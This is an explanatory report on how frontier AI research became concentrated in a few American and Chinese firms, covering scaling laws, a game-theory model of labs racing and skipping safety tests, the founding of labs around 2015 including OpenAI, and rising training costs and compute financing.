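# Concentration of AI research in large firms and state-backed labs in China and the United States, and the race between them

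## Labs, computing power and the meaning of a race

A small number of companies, most of them American or Chinese, now do most of the artificial intelligence (AI) research that needs very large amounts of computing power. The American companies include OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI, and the Chinese ones include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. A frontier lab trains models at or near the highest capability available at the time. A lab is state-backed if a government founded it, owns part of it or funds it substantially. Selling to a government or obeying its rules does not by itself make a lab state-backed.

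These companies compete closely. Critics, some of them inside the companies, fear that competition leads labs to build models faster than they can make them safe. Judging whether that fear is justified requires some knowledge of how the labs use their time and chips, and a more precise definition of "race" than the everyday one.

### How a lab trains a model

A deep-learning model is a large network of simple processing units, and the strength of each connection between them is a number called a weight. During training, the model produces an output for each example, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the error slightly. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes training runs over billions or trillions of examples. Language models are trained mostly to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki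 (2026), argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the field's many other techniques mostly harness the intelligence this one process produces.

The standard measure of how well a language model predicts text is its loss, or log-perplexity. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model is given the first three words and assigns a probability to the fourth. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, averaged over a whole test text. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 and one quarter gives 1.39, so lower is better.

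A model's loss falls in a regular way as training compute, the amount of calculation used to train it, increases. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) sets out these "scaling laws", in which loss follows a power law in the number of weights, the amount of data and training compute, which is proportional to the product of the other two. Loss is roughly proportional to C^(−α), where C is training compute. If α were 0.05, each tenfold increase in compute would multiply the loss by about 0.89. Each equal proportional reduction in loss therefore requires ten times as much compute as the one before, which largely explains why so few organisations can afford to train frontier models. The scaling laws are patterns fitted to data and lack the standing of laws of physics. The exponents can differ between datasets, and the shape of the curve may depend partly on how researchers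 fit it.

Lower loss matters mainly because it has so far gone with more useful models. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can forecast a model's strength after this first stage of training. That forecast leaves out whatever later stages add, and those stages have grown in importance. Bengio and colleagues attribute most of the past decade's gains to larger training runs, but more of the recent gains to later training and to letting models compute for longer before they answer.

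However, the first stage of training is still producing gains. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to figures that OpenAI published for 13 of its models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. OpenAI plotted the figures against date, not compute, so they do not separate the effect of larger runs from that of better data or methods.

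### From the start of a project to a release

Much of the work on a new model comes before the main training run. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing power, notes in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research rather than final training runs. Staff also collect and clean the data. In pre-training, the model then learns to predict large amounts of data, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model with broad knowledge. In post-training, the lab trains that model further on chosen examples and applies reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. It usually alternates this training with tests until the model meets its specification. Engineers add an interface, filters and tools,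 and the company releases the product, then monitors and updates it.

The development cycle is the time from the start of this work to the release. Outsiders can rarely see when work started, so they tend to count the months between releases, which is only a rough sign, because a lab works on several models at once. Epoch AI reckons that a lab with a million H100-equivalents could run dozens of training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at the same time. (An H100-equivalent is computing capacity equal to one Nvidia H100 chip, a unit that lets analysts add up chips of different makes.)

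Labs also use the same chips to serve customers. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) divides a lab's compute into shares for serving customers (i), capability research (x) and safety research (s), so that i + x + s = 1. His illustrative scenario sets x at 50 percent and s at 5 percent, which leaves 45 percent for customers. These figures are assumptions, not measurements of any lab, but the constraint is real because a chip running a safety experiment cannot answer a customer's question at the same time.

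Safety work is wider than the s in that equation. It has four parts:

- research on making models behave as intended
- testing before release, for dangerous abilities and for bad behaviour
- safeguards, such as filters that block harmful requests and answers
- monitoring of the model in use

Testing and safeguards can delay a model's release because they must be completed first. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers could not rule out that new models would help novices make biological weapons, and added safeguards before releasing them. Research and monitoring usually don't delay releases, but they compete with other projects for staff and computing power, and a lab can cut their share without changing a release date. A lab short of time would therefore probably cut testing first, while a lab short of chips would probably cut research first.

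A company can link research to release in its safety framework, a published statement of which risks it tests for and what it will do if a model crosses a threshold. If the framework forbids release until researchers have solved some problem, research can also cause delay. Twelve companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025, most of them without a legal duty to do so.

### Four kinds of concentration

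An industry is concentrated when a few parties hold most of it. Economists commonly measure this with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squared percentage shares. Four equal firms score 4 × 25², or 2,500, and a monopoly scores 10,000. American agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal firms that would produce the same score. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, applies the index to the whole AI supply chain and finds that concentration depends heavily on which part is measured. The index is near 1,150 for the use of frontier models, about the level of nine equal firms, and 10,000 for the machines that print the most advanced chips.

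One can count AI models or their users. Counts of models often rely on Epoch AI's list of notable models, which includes models for their performance, influence or historical importance. Such counts give a modest system the same weight as an enormous one.

Ownership and use of AI chips have to be counted separately, because OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and rent nearly everything they use. Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. This estimate compares chips by their peak speed, so it only approximates their real usefulness. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five frontier labs with the most computing power together used less than half of the world total. A lab may even rent from a rival, as Anthropic did in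 2026 when it agreed to rent an entire data centre, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from xAI (now SpaceXAI).

Talent, the people who know how to design and run training at this scale, is harder to measure because it has no standard unit, as computing power does in the H100-equivalent. It is also the least fixed of the four, since researchers can leave to join a competitor.

### A race between two labs

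A race is a competition in which being earlier than a rival is itself an advantage, so each side gains by speeding up. In many other markets, firms compete on price and quality, and it matters little who came first. An AI lab that gets ahead may win customers who would otherwise sign with someone else, and its stronger model may speed up its own next round of research.

Suppose that two equally able labs each have a model almost ready. Whichever wins the market gets 100 and the other gets nothing. Each must decide whether to spend three months on a safety test. If both test, or both skip the test, their chances of winning are even. If only one skips, it wins with a probability of 80 percent. Tested models are safe, but each untested model has a one-in-five chance of causing a disaster that leaves both labs with nothing. Multiplying the prize by the chance of winning it, and by the chance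 that no disaster happens, gives each lab's expected payoff:

| | Lab B tests | Lab B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A tests** | A 50, B 50 | A 16, B 64 |
| **Lab A skips** | A 64, B 16 | A 32, B 32 |

A does better by skipping whether B tests (64 against 50) or skips (32 against 16). B faces the same choice, so both skip. Each then expects 32 instead of the 50 it could have had if both had tested, and the chance of disaster rises from zero to 36 percent. Both skipping is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither lab can gain by changing its choice alone. Both labs would prefer that both test, but that is not an equilibrium because each could then gain by skipping. Game theorists call this pattern a prisoner's dilemma. Pacing, or deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up, runs into the same difficulty, since a lab that slows down alone expects only 16.

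How well the example applies to real labs depends on its numbers, above all the chance that an untested model causes disaster. If that chance rises to one in two, a lab that skips testing while its rival tests gets only 40, so it becomes an equilibrium for both to test. It is still an equilibrium for both to skip, because a lab whose rival skips gets 12.5 by skipping and 10 by testing. Each lab's choice then depends on what it expects the other to do. At seven in ten, testing is the better choice whatever the rival does. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) derives the same three zones for a different two-player game, with boundaries at risks of about 0.52 and 0.92. People who disagree about whether labs are bound to race may therefore be disagreeing about how dangerous the technology is, or about how dangerous the labs believe it to be. *Against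 racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the prisoner's dilemma as a description of the contest to build artificial general intelligence. It argues that advocates of racing overrate the prize, and that racing makes the opponent more likely to race too.

The table also assumes that each lab considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster, since both score zero. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman made this attitude a variable in their 2016 model of an AI race, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates. Their variable, enmity, is how much worse a party rates a rival's safe success than its own, from 0 (no worse) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). The table uses an enmity of 1. At an enmity of 0, a lab would value the outcome at 100 if both tested and at 80 if it alone skipped testing, so it would have no reason to skip. With these numbers, skipping against a rival that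 tests becomes the better choice at an enmity of about 0.59.

Lab B can test its model thoroughly and still lose everything if Lab A's untested model causes a disaster. This is a shared hazard, a risk of disaster that one lab's speed raises for every lab and for everyone else. In Gan's analysis, each lab counts only its own part of the hazard that its speed adds, while it keeps the whole benefit of arriving sooner. People outside the industry do not appear in the table. Some models of the race leave out shared hazards. In *To regulate or not* (2019), developers who follow safety procedures pay a cost and move more slowly, but the risk from cutting corners falls only on the developer who cuts them. Real labs face both kinds of risk. A scandal over a faulty product mostly hurts the company that sold it, so the company has a much stronger selfish reason to test for such faults than for shared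 hazards.

### Why a few firms can race

An industry can be both concentrated and fiercely competitive. Concentration depends on how many parties divide the industry between them, while a race depends on what each stands to gain by moving first. One wheat grower among thousands gains almost nothing by harvesting a week before a neighbour, but two labs with nearly interchangeable models can take customers from each other with every release. Large training runs cost too much for most would-be competitors, and the few labs that can afford them stay close together. Better methods may widen the gap between these labs and the rest, since *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that new algorithms improve efficiency far more for large training runs than for small ones. Two firms are enough for a race. In the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can go on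 developing at full speed indefinitely if the hazard is low.

In Gan's model, each added lab makes every lab race harder, provided that the industry's total hazard at a given research share does not depend on the number of labs. Fewer labs therefore need not race harder. A low number of firms alone does not show whether fragmentation, the division of an industry's resources among more separate labs, would intensify or weaken the race. Determining that requires models and evidence.

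### The causal chain

The argument that competition makes AI more dangerous is that, as rivals become more capable, a lab that fears being overtaken shortens its development cycle. This leaves less time for safety work, which raises the risk of harm.

Any of these steps could fail while the others held. Cycles might shorten because AI models now do part of the research, rather than because of competition. A lab might fit the same amount of testing into less time by automating it or hiring more people. Cutting safety work raises risk only to the extent that the work was effective, and Bengio and colleagues find little evidence on how well current practices perform outside the laboratory. Without evidence connecting them, faster releases are only a weak sign of neglected testing, and neglected testing is only a weak sign of harm. Bengio and colleagues write only that companies "may face trade-offs"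 between faster releases and efforts to reduce risk.

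## How the number of large deep-learning labs grew around 2015

Most of the companies that compete at the frontier today had no deep-learning lab in 2012, when universities did most of the research. Google had a research team, Google Brain, and *The Great A.I. Awakening* (2016) describes its progress on speech and image recognition from 2011 onwards. Microsoft's speech researchers were also using neural networks, and the London start-up DeepMind was two years old. Over the next six years, large technology companies in the United States and China opened or bought labs, and investors and donors funded new ones.

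### From a contest result to an auction

Histories of this expansion usually begin with the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which entrants wrote programs to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Each program made five guesses per photograph, and its error rate was the share of photographs for which all five were wrong. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won with AlexNet, a neural network with an error rate of 15.3 percent, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up.

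Some specialists had expected a result like AlexNet's. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, prefer to date the deep-learning era from 2010, because networks of similar size or depth already existed and the leading speech-recognition groups had accepted the method before the contest. But AlexNet won a public competition by a wide margin, which executives could understand without reading the papers.

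Hinton and his two students formed a company, DNNresearch, and put it up for sale. *The Secret Auction That Set Off the Race for AI Supremacy* (Metz, 2021) recounts the bidding at a casino hotel by Lake Tahoe in December 2012. The four bidders, Google, Microsoft, Baidu and DeepMind, never gathered in one place. Google won the company, which had three people and no products, with an offer of $44 million.

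Other companies then tried to hire the remaining senior researchers. Google bought DNNresearch in March 2013, and Facebook hired Yann LeCun, another neural-network pioneer, that December (Braun, 2014). Amazon also set up a research lab. Google bought DeepMind in early 2014, for £400 million according to the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence in *AI 'cheating' scandal makes computer science sound like a sport* (2015). Baidu, which had opened an Institute of Deep Learning in 2013, hired Andrew Ng of Stanford in 2014 to lead its research. Microsoft already had the staff it needed, and its researchers introduced residual networks in 2015. In *Issue 35* of the newsletter *Import AI*, Clark (2017) ranks that result and AlexNet as the ImageNet contest's two great surprises.

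Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others announced OpenAI in December 2015. It began as a non-profit, and its research director was Sutskever, one of the three authors of AlexNet.

In China, start-ups came before most of the large companies' labs. Megvii, founded in 2011, and SenseTime, founded in 2014, both sold face recognition. Tencent opened its AI Lab in 2016. Alibaba launched its DAMO Academy in October 2017 and promised to spend $15 billion on research over three years. The government had published its national AI plan three months before the launch, but Baidu, SenseTime and Tencent had all entered the field before the plan was published.

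The Chinese newcomers published many papers, but other researchers cited most of these companies less than the American leaders. *Who is leading in AI?* (Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen, 2023) ranks Huawei fourth and Tencent sixth among companies by number of papers published from 2010 to 2023. Of the Chinese companies, only SenseTime came close to the American leaders in citations per author, with 37 compared with 26 for Microsoft and 47 for DeepMind. These figures cover only academic publishing and may understate Chinese research, because Tencent had received more patents since 2010 than either Google or Microsoft.

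### Counting the entrants

Nobody took a census of labs in these years, and the nearest substitute is Epoch AI's database of AI models, which grew out of a dataset that Sevilla and colleagues compiled. An early extract lists 45 systems from 2012 to 2018 for which researchers could estimate training compute. The table counts the organisations behind those systems and treats DeepMind as separate from Google throughout. The last column comes from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which uses a much newer version of the database and counts notable models instead of organisations.

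| Year | Organisations in the early extract | Companies among them | Notable models in the newer version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 2 | none | – |
| 2013 | 9 | 3 (Google, DeepMind, Xerox) | – |
| 2014 | 9 | 2 (Google, Microsoft) | 33 |
| 2015 | 6 | 4 (Google, DeepMind, Microsoft, Baidu) | 29 |
| 2016 | 5 | 3 (Google, DeepMind, Microsoft) | 49 |
| 2017 | 10 | 3 (Google, DeepMind, OpenAI) | 55 |
| 2018 | 5 | 3 (Google, DeepMind, OpenAI) | 37 |

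The number of companies in the extract reaches four in 2015 and then falls back to three, which does not support the idea that many new labs appeared. However, the extract is a poor way to detect new labs, because it includes a lab only if the lab published a system that the compilers judged important, often by its citations, and whose training compute they could estimate. Facebook, Tencent and Alibaba are missing for the whole period, although all three had labs by the end of 2017. The extract also credits OpenAI with a system from December 2014, a year before OpenAI existed, probably because one of the system's authors later worked there. The table omits that credit.

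One productive company can raise the count of notable models by itself, so the count doesn't show how many labs there were. Stanford HAI warns that the database is hand-picked and not a census. Its coverage of the years around 2015 is also thin compared with later years. In *70 Years of AI*, Malik finds 944 models from 2024 in the wider database, more than from 1950 to 2018 combined.

Figures from the time show the growth more clearly, though none of them measures the number of labs directly. The organisers of ImageNet reported 36 teams in 2014, up from 24 the year before. Many of those teams came from universities, and a company working on speech or translation had no reason to enter. The series also ends in 2017, when the last contest was held. Inside Google, the number of deep-learning projects grew from two in 2012 to more than 1,000 by late 2016, according to The Week's *Google has more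 than 1,000 artificial intelligence projects in the works*. Vanian (2016), in *Google Artificial Intelligence Whiz Describes Our Sci-Fi Future*, gives the same total and lists YouTube, translation and photos among the products that benefited. This total measures how far one company had adopted deep learning, and it counts a minor feature the same as a major system.

*Million-dollar babies* (2016), an article in *The Economist*, cites an estimate by the data firm Quid that technology giants including Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu spent about $8.5 billion on AI deals in 2015, four times as much as in 2010. That sum excludes salaries and the cost of labs the companies built themselves, and some of the deals reduced the number of independent labs.

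The dates when labs opened are the best evidence of entry into the field. Between 2013 and 2017, Facebook, Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba opened labs, and OpenAI and SenseTime were founded. Google's purchase of DeepMind removed one independent competitor. By this count, the field had a net gain of five large labs in five years, and a looser definition of "large" would add more.

### Why companies entered when they did

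Neural networks were decades old by 2012. Jeff Dean, who helped found Google Brain, blamed their earlier decline on a lack of computing power and of large, interesting datasets, in a talk summarised in High Scalability's *Jeff Dean on Large-Scale Deep Learning at Google*. Graphics chips, sold cheaply to video game players, supplied the computing power. AlexNet ran on two graphics cards. A later estimate puts the chip time for its final training run at about nine dollars at 2020 prices, excluding salaries and failed experiments.

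Cheap chips alone cannot explain the timing. Sevilla and colleagues trace the idea of training on graphics chips to 2005 at the latest, and researchers had trained image-recognition networks on them by 2006. Companies waited until the method had beaten its competitors on tasks they cared about. By then the hardware cost almost nothing, but very few people knew how to use it, which is why Google paid $44 million for three researchers. Newcomers at this stage needed talent far more than data centres. That was already changing by 2017, when the chip time for AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing system, cost about $1.5 million on the same basis.

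Open publication made it easier to catch up. Labs described their methods in papers that anyone could read and tested them on the same photographs, so each could build on the last result and see how far behind it was. eWeek's *Google Exec Outlines Advances in Deep Learning* gives the best error rate in the ImageNet image-recognition competition as 25.7 percent in 2011, 11.7 percent in 2013 and 6.7 percent in 2014. In early 2015 Baidu reported 6 percent and Microsoft 4.9 percent. Publication also helped a lab's rivals. Google researchers introduced the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in June 2017, and OpenAI used it for the first GPT model a year later.

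Free software probably mattered less for the first companies to enter the field than for later ones. The Bau Lab's history of the field dates the programming library Torch to 2002, Theano to 2010 and Caffe to 2014. Google released its library, TensorFlow, in 2015, after Facebook and Baidu had opened their labs. MESA lists Coca-Cola, eBay and Uber among TensorFlow's later adopters. These companies wanted to use deep learning in their business and had no plans to compete at the frontier.

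A different motive was fear that Google would dominate the field. By early 2014 Google owned Google Brain, DNNresearch and DeepMind, and Cottier and colleagues found that its labs ran the largest training runs for much of the decade. OpenAI's founders provide the clearest evidence that this lead itself prompted a competitor to enter.

### OpenAI as a counterweight to Google

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, first filed in 2024, made many of the founders' private emails public, and OpenAI published others in its defence. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces one that Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, sent to Musk on 25 May 2015. Altman wrote that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first." He proposed a "Manhattan Project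 for AI" that would try to recruit many of the top 50 or so researchers and offer them pay like that at a start-up, while a non-profit held the technology for the world.

The founders wanted to compete with Google, but they also planned a safety rule. In November 2015 Altman told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity.

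Altman and Greg Brockman, another founder, had planned to raise $100 million for OpenAI. Musk objected that they needed a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending" (Fortune, 2024), and he suggested announcing a commitment of $1 billion. As a non-profit, OpenAI raised less than $45 million from Musk and somewhat more than $90 million from other donors.

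Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes a message in which Altman said he had heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone at OpenAI "to try to kill it." In 2016, according to Tom's Hardware, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be "really bad news". In the race model's terms, Musk's enmity towards DeepMind was high.

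The emails are better evidence of motive than later interviews because the founders wrote them privately and at the time. But parties to a lawsuit chose which ones to release, and other founders may have cared more about the science or about safety than about Google. The emails support the conclusion that OpenAI was partly an attempt to offset one lab's lead, but they don't show that this was the only reason for founding it, or every founder's main reason.

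Altman's argument depends on the premise that somebody will certainly build the technology. If so, a new lab changes only who builds it, and a more careful one is an improvement. But if the number of labs also affects how fast all of them move, as in Gan's model, a careful newcomer can still make the whole industry less careful. OpenAI quickly became a serious competitor. Cottier and colleagues report that it soon matched the training compute of DeepMind's AlphaGo systems, which had set the frontier. It is much harder to establish whether the field would have moved more slowly without OpenAI, because Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu were expanding anyway.

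### The Baidu case

A 2015 incident at the ImageNet contest was an early sign of how competition might affect research practice. The organisers kept the correct labels for the test photographs secret, and teams could submit their programs' guesses to a scoring server at most twice a week. In May 2015 Baidu's researchers announced an error rate of 4.58 percent, ahead of Google's 4.82 percent. In June the organisers reported that the Baidu team had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions in about six months. They asked the team not to use the server or enter the contest for a year, and Baidu apologised.

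Extra submissions help because scores depend partly on luck. The test set had 100,000 photographs, so a program with a true error rate of 5 percent would typically score within about 0.07 percentage points of that rate. If a team submits 200 equally good programs whose mistakes are unrelated, its best score will overstate their accuracy by about 0.19 points on average. Baidu's margin over Google was 0.24 points. Variants of one program share most of their mistakes, which reduces the gain from luck, but a team can add to it by using each score to decide what to change next.

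In *Baidu and the Imagenet Challenge* (2015), Lawrence blamed the high stakes, suggesting that the culprit might have been a young person under pressure in a multimillion-dollar contest over who had the deepest network. He also blamed the research community for creating that contest, and noted that leading media had covered the result before anyone had reviewed the paper.

His explanation is plausible, but a single case can't establish it. People also break rules in fields with little money at stake, and nobody compared the rate of violations before and after companies arrived. The organisers caught this violation because the server kept records. Most importantly, the rule protected the fairness of a contest and had nothing to do with safety, so the case isn't evidence that labs were skipping safety tests, which hardly existed for such systems. It does show that a team at a large lab distorted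 a measurement when small differences in rank brought publicity.

### Early promises about racing

Public statements about AI risk only gradually began to address competition between labs. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangers from powerful technologies, published an open letter that thousands of researchers and others eventually signed. The letter recommended more research on making AI systems robust and beneficial, but did not address how labs should behave towards one another. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had already circulated their model of an AI race in 2013.

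Two years later, the institute brought researchers and executives together at Asilomar in California and published 23 principles. The fifth, headed "Race Avoidance", reads: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." The signatories included Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Sutskever of OpenAI, whose labs were competing for the same researchers. The principle named no standards, set up no body to check compliance and did not specify what a signatory should do if a rival cut corners.

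OpenAI made a more specific promise in the Charter it published in April 2018. It feared that the late stages of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) could become a race with no time for adequate precautions. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that are better than humans at most economically valuable work. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project." It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be that the project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

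Such a promise could help in a prisoner's dilemma, because a leader who trusts it has less reason to hurry. How much it binds OpenAI depends on who decides whether the conditions are met, and the Charter leaves that to OpenAI. The founders had started OpenAI because they did not want Google to be first, so they could easily have judged a leading Google project insufficiently value-aligned. The clause also depends on one project being clearly ahead. If several labs were close together, OpenAI could always say that no rival was near enough, or that helping one would only make the others hurry.

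The promise was still in the Charter in November 2025, when *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) quoted it. By then OpenAI had several strong rivals, including Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, but it had never announced that any of them met the conditions. The two companies cooperated in 2025 on a pilot exercise to evaluate the alignment of AI models, but they kept competing. Felstead treats the labs as private companies with an incentive to beat their competitors, whatever their public commitments. The clause has therefore had no visible effect on OpenAI's conduct, and nobody has seen whether the company would keep its promise.

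## Why frontier research gathered in a few firms, and how concentrated it is

The companies that entered the field around 2015 had enough hardware but too few researchers. A decade later, the chip time for one leading model cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and this rise in cost is the main reason frontier research gathered in a few firms. Only firms with large revenues or wealthy investors could pay for the chips. These firms used the money their models earned to buy more chips, and researchers moved to the firms that had them.

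### What a leading model costs

The best-documented part of the cost is the chip time for the final training run. The table lists this time at roughly what a customer would have paid to rent the chips.

| Model | Developer | Year | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Google | 2017 | $930 |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 2020 | $4.6 million |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 2023 | $78 million |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google | 2023 | $192 million |
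| Grok 4 | xAI | 2025 | $490 million |

The figures for the Transformer and GPT-4 come from Stanford's AI Index via the chart site Voronoi, and the Gemini figure comes from Visual Capitalist's *Charted*. Meyer (2024), in *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear*, cites the cloud company Lambda for the GPT-3 figure. The Transformer cost far less to train than AlphaGo Zero did in the same year. From GPT-3 to Grok 4, training costs grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year. Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2024) found a similar rate, a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, for the models that used the most computing power.

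These are outsiders' estimates. For Grok 4, Epoch AI multiplied an estimated 246 million chip-hours by a rental price of about $2 an hour, and the chip-hour estimate rests on vague public statements by xAI. A second method starts from the purchase price of the chips and counts only the share of their working life used for the training run. Both methods give $490 million for Grok 4, but the second gives only about $40 million for GPT-4 and $30 million for Gemini Ultra. The gap is probably widest for Gemini because Google designs its own chips and doesn't pay a cloud company's profit margin.

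The newest estimates of how fast costs are rising differ. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg uses the second method to track the cost of the most expensive run to date. By July 2026 that record was roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4, so it had about doubled each year. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that training costs grow 3.5 times a year, which would have multiplied them by 43 in three years. Growth may have slowed, or Poleg's data may be missing the most expensive recent runs, since several leading developers have stopped disclosing how long they train and on how much data. In 2024 Epoch AI forecast runs costing more than $1 billion by 2027, while the record on Poleg's chart was still in the hundreds of millions of dollars in mid-2026.

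A lab also has to pay for staff, failed attempts and experiments, so its whole research budget is a better guide to the cost of competing at the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing power for research and training in 2025. When the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai went public, they published accounts covering part of that year. MiniMax spent $142 million on computing power for the same purposes in nine months, and Z.ai spent $183 million in six. At an annual rate, Anthropic spent about 22 times as much as MiniMax and 11 times as much as Z.ai.

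### Who can pay

The cost of training a model is fixed, however many people use it. A model that costs $500 million to train costs $500 per customer if it has a million customers, and $5 if it has a hundred million. A small competitor must therefore charge more for an equally good model or lose money. *Neural Network Effects*, from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, identifies this as one of the forces pushing the industry towards a few large firms. Another is that one model can serve many trades, from copyediting to medical diagnosis, so a firm that has paid for it once can sell it in all of them.

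Google and Meta could pay for frontier research out of their advertising profits. OpenAI and Anthropic had to raise money from investors, and some Chinese labs also had state money. The sums have grown large enough to strain even the richest companies. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that the biggest American data-centre companies will spend $770 billion on capital investments in 2026. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle were on course in June for their cash investments to exceed the cash from their operations by the third quarter.

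### From revenue to chips to researchers

OpenAI reportedly took in $28 million in 2022. By August 2026 its revenue was running at more than $40 billion a year, and Anthropic's had reportedly reached an annual rate of $65 billion by the end of July. The two figures are not exactly comparable, because Anthropic counts the full price of sales made through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its own share. Together the two companies now earn a little over half the revenue of a generative AI market that is approaching $200 billion a year. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) describes a feedback loop in which better AI brings in more revenue, which buys more computing power, which produces better AI.

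The loop did not pay for itself until recently. In the last quarter of 2025, Anthropic earned less than 70 cents for each dollar it spent on computing power, and investors covered the difference. By the second quarter of 2026, it had revenue of $11.6 billion against computing costs of $5.6 billion, according to Tully's (2026) *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, which draws on the company's share prospectus. It spent the money on more chips. Its spending on computing power and infrastructure rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

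The loop could also run in reverse. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, finds at least $542 billion in compute commitments in the company's prospectus. Tully adds up the contracts differently, gets $630 billion, and notes that Anthropic cannot cancel 70 percent of that. If sales disappointed, the company would still owe most of the money. It also has a strong reason to keep its models ahead of its competitors', since it needs the revenue to pay for the chips.

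Researchers have moved to the firms with the most chips partly because many ideas can only be tested with them. A university may be unable to afford to test an idea at the scale that matters. According to Epoch AI, Mark Zuckerberg promised recruits "industry-leading levels of compute" when Meta rebuilt its AI division in 2025. He also offered them enormous pay, so it is hard to tell which persuaded them. These moves reinforce this concentration, because investors fund labs with well-known researchers.

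### Why OpenAI and Anthropic own few chips

A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion to build and equip, and about $0.9 billion a year to run. OpenAI was using 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, which would have cost it roughly $72 billion to build. Its revenue in August 2025 was running at $13 billion a year. Renting let AI developers spread the cost over time, and cloud companies already had sites, power connections and credit. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as OpenAI's main suppliers, and Amazon and Google as Anthropic's. Anthropic's own capital spending was only $482 million in the first half of 2026.

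Outside lenders have made it possible to rent on a much larger scale. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a deal in which investors committed $34.5 billion to a special-purpose company that buys more than a gigawatt of Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The lease payments repay the loans. Broadcom, which profits from sales of the chips, has promised to cover most of the losses if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders with that protection accepted 5.75 percent interest on the largest part of the debt. Those without it, who are also repaid last, wanted 8.5 percent. A further $15.2 billion of debt, with some backing from Google, is paying for five data centres. Anthropic announced the programme when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion.

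This arrangement leaves the two labs dependent on their rivals. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Anthropic computing power, own shares in it, buy its models and compete with it. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that they could "prioritize their own compute needs". According to SpaceX's prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX, which owns SpaceXAI, $1.25 billion a month to rent data centres, and either side can end the agreement with 90 days' notice. In late 2026 Anthropic began to lease dedicated data centres, with rent of $125.2 billion over five years, but partners will still find the land and power and run the buildings.

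### Counting models

The most widely cited measure of concentration is a count of notable models. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of its AI Index, counts 95 for 2025, based on a 12 February 2026 snapshot of Epoch AI's database. Companies produced 87 of them and universities produced one. Companies and universities jointly produced five, and other organisations produced two. OpenAI led with 19, followed by Google with 12, Alibaba with 11 and Anthropic with 7.

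American organisations contributed to 50 of the 95 models, and Chinese ones to 30. The web version of the same chapter, which Stanford HAI updated later, gives 59 and 35. In both versions, the American total is about 1.7 times the Chinese one. Some models count for two countries, because a model is counted for every country where one of its authors' institutions is based.

The clearest change since 2012 is that universities have nearly disappeared from the count of notable models. From 2014 to 2025, Google contributed to 191 notable models, while Tsinghua and Stanford, the most productive universities, contributed to 26 each. Academics still do AI research, but setting a record now usually takes more chips than a university can afford, and the count doesn't include work such as explaining why a model fails or inventing a better test for it.

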